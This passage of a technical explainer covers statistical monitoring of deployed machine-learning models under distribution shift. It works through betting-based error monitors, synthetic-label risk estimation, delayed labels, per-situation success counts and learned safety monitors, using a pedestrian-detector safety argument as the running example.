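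Putting a system into use can also cut off the supply of labels. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) considers a company that releases some changes to a support chatbot based on automated scores and runs live experiments only on the rest. If high scores stop leading to solved problems, the results of those experiments can stay the same. The paper proposes also running live experiments on a random fraction of the changes approved by score.

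### Monitoring the error rate as labels arrive

Checking an audit's results every day causes the same build-up of false alarms as repeating a drift test. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, solve this with the kind of betting used in conformal martingales, except that they bet on the model's errors. The capital starts at 1, and after t labels it is

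M_t = Π (1 + λᵢ · (zᵢ − ε))

where zᵢ is the loss on input i (1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one), ε is the tolerated error rate, and λᵢ is the size of the bet, which may depend only on earlier labels. As long as the expected loss never exceeds ε, Ville's inequality again limits the chance that the capital ever reaches 1/δ to at most δ. The method makes no assumption about the kind of shift.

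With ε = 4% and λ = 0.52, a wrong answer multiplies the capital by 1.5 and a right one by 0.979. At an error rate of 4%, the bet is fair. At the winter rate of 6%, the capital typically takes about 660 labels, or a week, to grow from 1 to 20, the alarm level for δ = 5%. At an error rate of 5%, even the best fixed bet needs about 2,500 labels, or 25 days, to reach that level.

In practice nobody knows the best bet. Timans and colleagues adapt it to the average and spread of the losses so far, and bet nothing while that average is below the limit. They tested the method with one label per step, allowing a 10% error rate and a 10% chance of a false alarm. A model's error rate depends on a threshold that its user sets, so they monitored many thresholds at once and compared betting with a simple running average of the losses:

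| Task | Average delay, running average | Thresholds with too many false alarms, running average | Average delay, betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting outliers among photos | 77 steps | 71% | 349 steps |
| Classifying land use in satellite images | 137 steps | 3% | 239 steps |
| Predicting the wear of ship turbines | 146 steps | 9% | 394 steps |

Betting raised no false alarms at any threshold, but it was slow. In the satellite test, where each step represented one day, the average delay was about eight months. These results also depend on forgetting old data. For the turbines, the delay was 1,416 steps when the bets used the whole history and 394 when they used only the last 50 steps.

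The false alarm guarantee requires the expected loss to stay within the limit given everything that has happened so far. Clustered errors in a video can violate this even when the average is 3%, so an audit should again use single images from randomly chosen drives. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) warns of a related problem in monitors whose scores are dependent because the model's forecast errors are dependent.

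Timans and colleagues prove that the alarm will eventually sound if the violation persists, but they don't guarantee anything about future error rates. If the distribution never changed, they could reverse the bets to show that the error rate is below the limit, and the result would hold indefinitely, but it wouldn't under an unknown shift.

### Combining a few true labels with synthetic ones

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, stretch a small number of labels further. A second model supplies synthetic labels for many unlabelled inputs, and the true labels correct its bias. The estimated error rate has two parts:

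R̂ = η · (average synthetic loss on unlabelled inputs) + average of (true loss − η · synthetic loss) on labelled inputs

The constant η sets how much weight the synthetic labels get. Suppose η = 1, and the pedestrian detector disagrees with the synthetic labels on 2% of 10,000 unlabelled images. On 500 labelled images, it disagrees with the true labels on 3% and with the synthetic labels on 1.8%. The estimate is then 2% + (3% − 1.8%) = 3.2%. The synthetic terms cancel on average, so the estimate is unbiased however poor the second model is, though a good one makes it less noisy.

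The method raises an alarm when a lower bound on the average error rate since release exceeds a threshold, set at an upper bound on the original rate plus a tolerance. It caps the chance of ever raising a false alarm, at a generous 25% in most of the tests. In one test, Zhang and colleagues gradually added noise to small photos, with one true label and 15 unlabelled photos per step. The average error rate itself crossed the alarm threshold at step 600. Their method raised the alarm at about step 760, and a monitor using only the true labels raised it at about step 800. A monitor without labels never raised it.

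The synthetic labels cut the delay from 200 steps to 160. In a test on a language model that answers questions, they cut it from about 250 steps to 220. Better labelling models helped more. The average alarm came at step 509 with the weakest model and at step 450 with GPT-4.1.

In the scooter case, a second model that follows the old rule would not help with detection, because its synthetic losses would stay the same. Only the true labels would show the rise in loss.

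Averaging the error rate since release also adds a delay. If the pedestrian detector's error rate is 3% for 100 days and then 5%, the average reaches 4% only after another 100 days, and the method has nothing to detect until then. Timans and colleagues monitor the current error rate, which suits a safety argument better.

### Labels that arrive late

Both methods assume that some labels arrive at every step. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes fields where labels arrive days, weeks or months after the decision, such as fraud detection, credit scoring and clinical risk assessment. This delay adds to the detection time. If outcomes take 90 days and the audit then needs eight days' worth of labels, a new rule can do damage for 98 days before anyone notices.

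Late labels can also arrive in a biased order. A borrower may default in the third month, while full repayment is known only at the end of the loan's term, so the first outcomes are mostly defaults. Engineers can avoid this bias by waiting for the outcomes of a whole batch of decisions.

For camera images, people can supply labels within days, and the main constraint is cost. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) describes a method that requests labels only when its performance estimate becomes too uncertain. A new rule that leaves the inputs unchanged would not increase that uncertainty, so it would not trigger a request. Random audits therefore have to run on a schedule.

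### Updating the error rate for each situation

Labels are more useful if engineers record the conditions in which each was collected. CUBICS, the framework from August 2026 by Herd and colleagues, keeps a running count of successes r and failures s for every situation, such as a rainy night. With no strong prior opinion, the estimated success rate is

(r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

and the share of the estimate that rests on the prior is 2 / (r + s + 2), which they call the uncertainty. For people in fog at dawn or dusk, with 5 found and 17 missed, the estimate is 25% and the uncertainty is 8%. The test data contained a single truck on a foggy night, which the network missed. A raw success rate would be 0%, while CUBICS gives 33% with an uncertainty of 67%, a clear sign that engineers need more data.

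A car may not be able to identify its situation with certainty. If it assigns 80% probability to rain and 20% to dry weather, a failure adds 0.8 to the count for rain and 0.2 to the count for dry weather. In a simulation with eight situations and 5,000 observations, the estimates approached the true rates. Misidentifying the situation makes bad conditions look better than they are. When Herd and colleagues moved successes and failures from clear days into the count for fog, the fog estimate rose quickly because fog had few observations of its own.

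CUBICS can count failures only if the correct answers are known. Herd and colleagues suggest collecting data in shadow mode, where the network processes real images without influencing the car. Shadow mode also shortens the period of exposure, because engineers can do much of the audit before anyone depends on the result.

CUBICS never discards old counts, so its estimates are slow to reflect a change within a situation. If a situation has 10,000 observations with a 3% error rate and the rate then rises to 5%, the estimate is still only 3.2% after another 1,000 observations. The method also has no count for a situation that nobody listed. Herd and colleagues acknowledge both limits.

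### Learning a monitor of performance

Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, use labels before release to train a monitor that works without them. Their method, developed mainly at the University of York, has seven steps:

1. List the factors that could harm performance, and find ways to simulate them.
2. Apply them to ordinary images at several strengths and in every combination.
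3. Measure the network's accuracy on each degraded dataset.
4. Assign each dataset to a safety level according to that accuracy.
5. Split the images into training and test sets.
6. Train a second network to predict the safety level from an image.
7. Test it.

The monitor was tested on a classifier of speed-limit signs that was right 98% of the time. Combining five strengths of haze with five of blur turned 4,110 photos into 25 datasets with 102,750 images. The classifier's accuracy was at least 70% on 15 datasets, where the car may drive normally, between 40% and 70% on seven, where it has to slow down, and below 40% on three, where it has to stop or hand over to a person. The monitor predicted the right level for 92% of test images.

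This is a better target than novelty, because the alarm level comes from what the car can tolerate. The 92% is less impressive than it sounds, because always answering "drive normally" would be right 60% of the time, and a random split of the images put versions of the same photo in both the training and test sets. The test also used only the haze and blur that the monitor had learned from. Vardal and colleagues say more realistic tests are needed.

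The levels are also too coarse to show the changes in the pedestrian example. A rise from 3% to 5% would leave the network well within the top level. Like any monitor without labels, this one can't detect the new rule about scooters.

### The pedestrian detector's argument, rewritten

The original argument said that the error rate is 3% because it was 3% in testing and conditions have not changed. The rewritten version starts from the latest audit, which bounds the recent error rate at 3.6%. It then has to show that nothing harmful has happened since, and this takes four separate claims:

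| Claim | Evidence | Miss rate | Response to an alarm | What remains assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unfamiliar inputs:** the car notices unfamiliar objects in time | An out-of-distribution detector, tested on video of held-out objects such as shop-window dummies | Measured for each tested kind of object, unknown for the rest | Slow down, and save the recording for labelling | Untested objects are no harder to detect |
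| **Mix of inputs:** known situations are as common as before | Counts of night, rain and unlit roads, using one image per drive | 10% for a doubling of the night share, with 150 drives | Recalculate the error rate with the new shares, and restrict night driving if it exceeds 4% | The error rate within each situation is the same, and the list of situations is complete |
| **Class frequencies:** pedestrians are as common as before | How often the network reports one, using one image per drive | 10% for a change like the school route, with about 35 drives | Label a sample from the new route, and recalculate the error rate | Pedestrians look the same |
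| **Input–answer relation:** the same image still has the same correct answer | Random audits, and a record of every change to the labelling rules | 10% for the scooter rule, with 800 labels | Relabel the test set under the new rule, then retrain | Annotators apply the current rule, and it has not changed since the last audit |

The false alarm rate is 1% for the two counts and 5% for the audit. Each miss rate in the table is for a change of a stated size, and smaller changes are easier to miss.

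The audit covers all four kinds of change, but it is slow. Monitors on a fleet of 1,000 cars would detect within a day that night images now make up 40% of the total. At 100 labels a day, an audit would take about four days to detect the resulting doubling of the error rate. The monitors cover the time between audits and indicate what kind of change to look for.

An audit can provide little evidence for the claim about unfamiliar inputs. Suppose 1 image in 10,000 contains an unfamiliar object, and engineers want to show that the detector misses at most a tenth of these objects. They would have to show that missed objects appear in at most 1 in 100,000 images, which takes about 300,000 labelled images with no misses. Staged tests with chosen objects take much less work, but the miss rate they measure applies only to those objects.

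The claim about class frequencies needs an audit because a change in how pedestrians look can be mistaken for a change in how many there are. Dark rain capes raise the share of pedestrians that the network misses from 7% to 17%, so the share of images it classifies as containing a pedestrian falls from 20.2% to 18.2%. An engineer who assumes that pedestrians look the same will conclude that there are fewer of them and calculate an error rate of 2.9%, when the true rate is 5%.

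In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) aim for a single guarantee. They propose to group a network's past decisions into regions of its feature space, bound the error within each region, and bound how often future inputs will fall outside the checked regions. They leave the formula that combines the two bounds to future work. Both bounds refer to the distribution of inputs in operation, so past decisions support them only if that distribution stays the same.

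### The floor on what silence can prove

Suppose the prior probability of a change is 10%, and 3 of those 10 points are changes in the correct answers that leave the inputs as they were. An ideal monitor without labels catches every other change and has a false alarm rate of 5%. Write π for the total prior probability, c for the part with unchanged inputs and α for the false alarm rate. Bayes' rule gives

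P(changed | silence) = c(1 − α) / ((1 − π)(1 − α) + c(1 − α)) = c / (1 − π + c)

which is 0.03 / 0.93 ≈ 3.2%. The false alarm rate cancels out, so no choice of threshold can lower this figure, and more silence about the same period can't either. If every month brings the same risks, the probability that the rule has changed at some point grows. After twelve silent months, it is 1 − (0.90/0.93)¹² ≈ 33%.

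There are two ways to get below the floor. The manufacturer can show that such changes are rarer, for instance because it controls the labelling rules itself and records every revision. If this cuts the 3 points to 0.5, the floor drops to about 0.5%. Alternatively, it can run an audit. With 800 labels, the audit misses the scooter rule 10% of the time and raises a false alarm 5% of the time. If all 3 points are changes of that size, then after a silent month and a passed audit the probability of a change is

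0.03 × 0.1 / (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.03 × 0.1) ≈ 0.35%

Smaller changes pass the audit more often. A rule that makes another 0.5% of answers wrong would usually pass, but it would raise the error rate only to 3.5%, which is within the car's limit. A rule that makes another 1.2% wrong would pass about four times in ten and raise the error rate to 4.2%, just over the limit.
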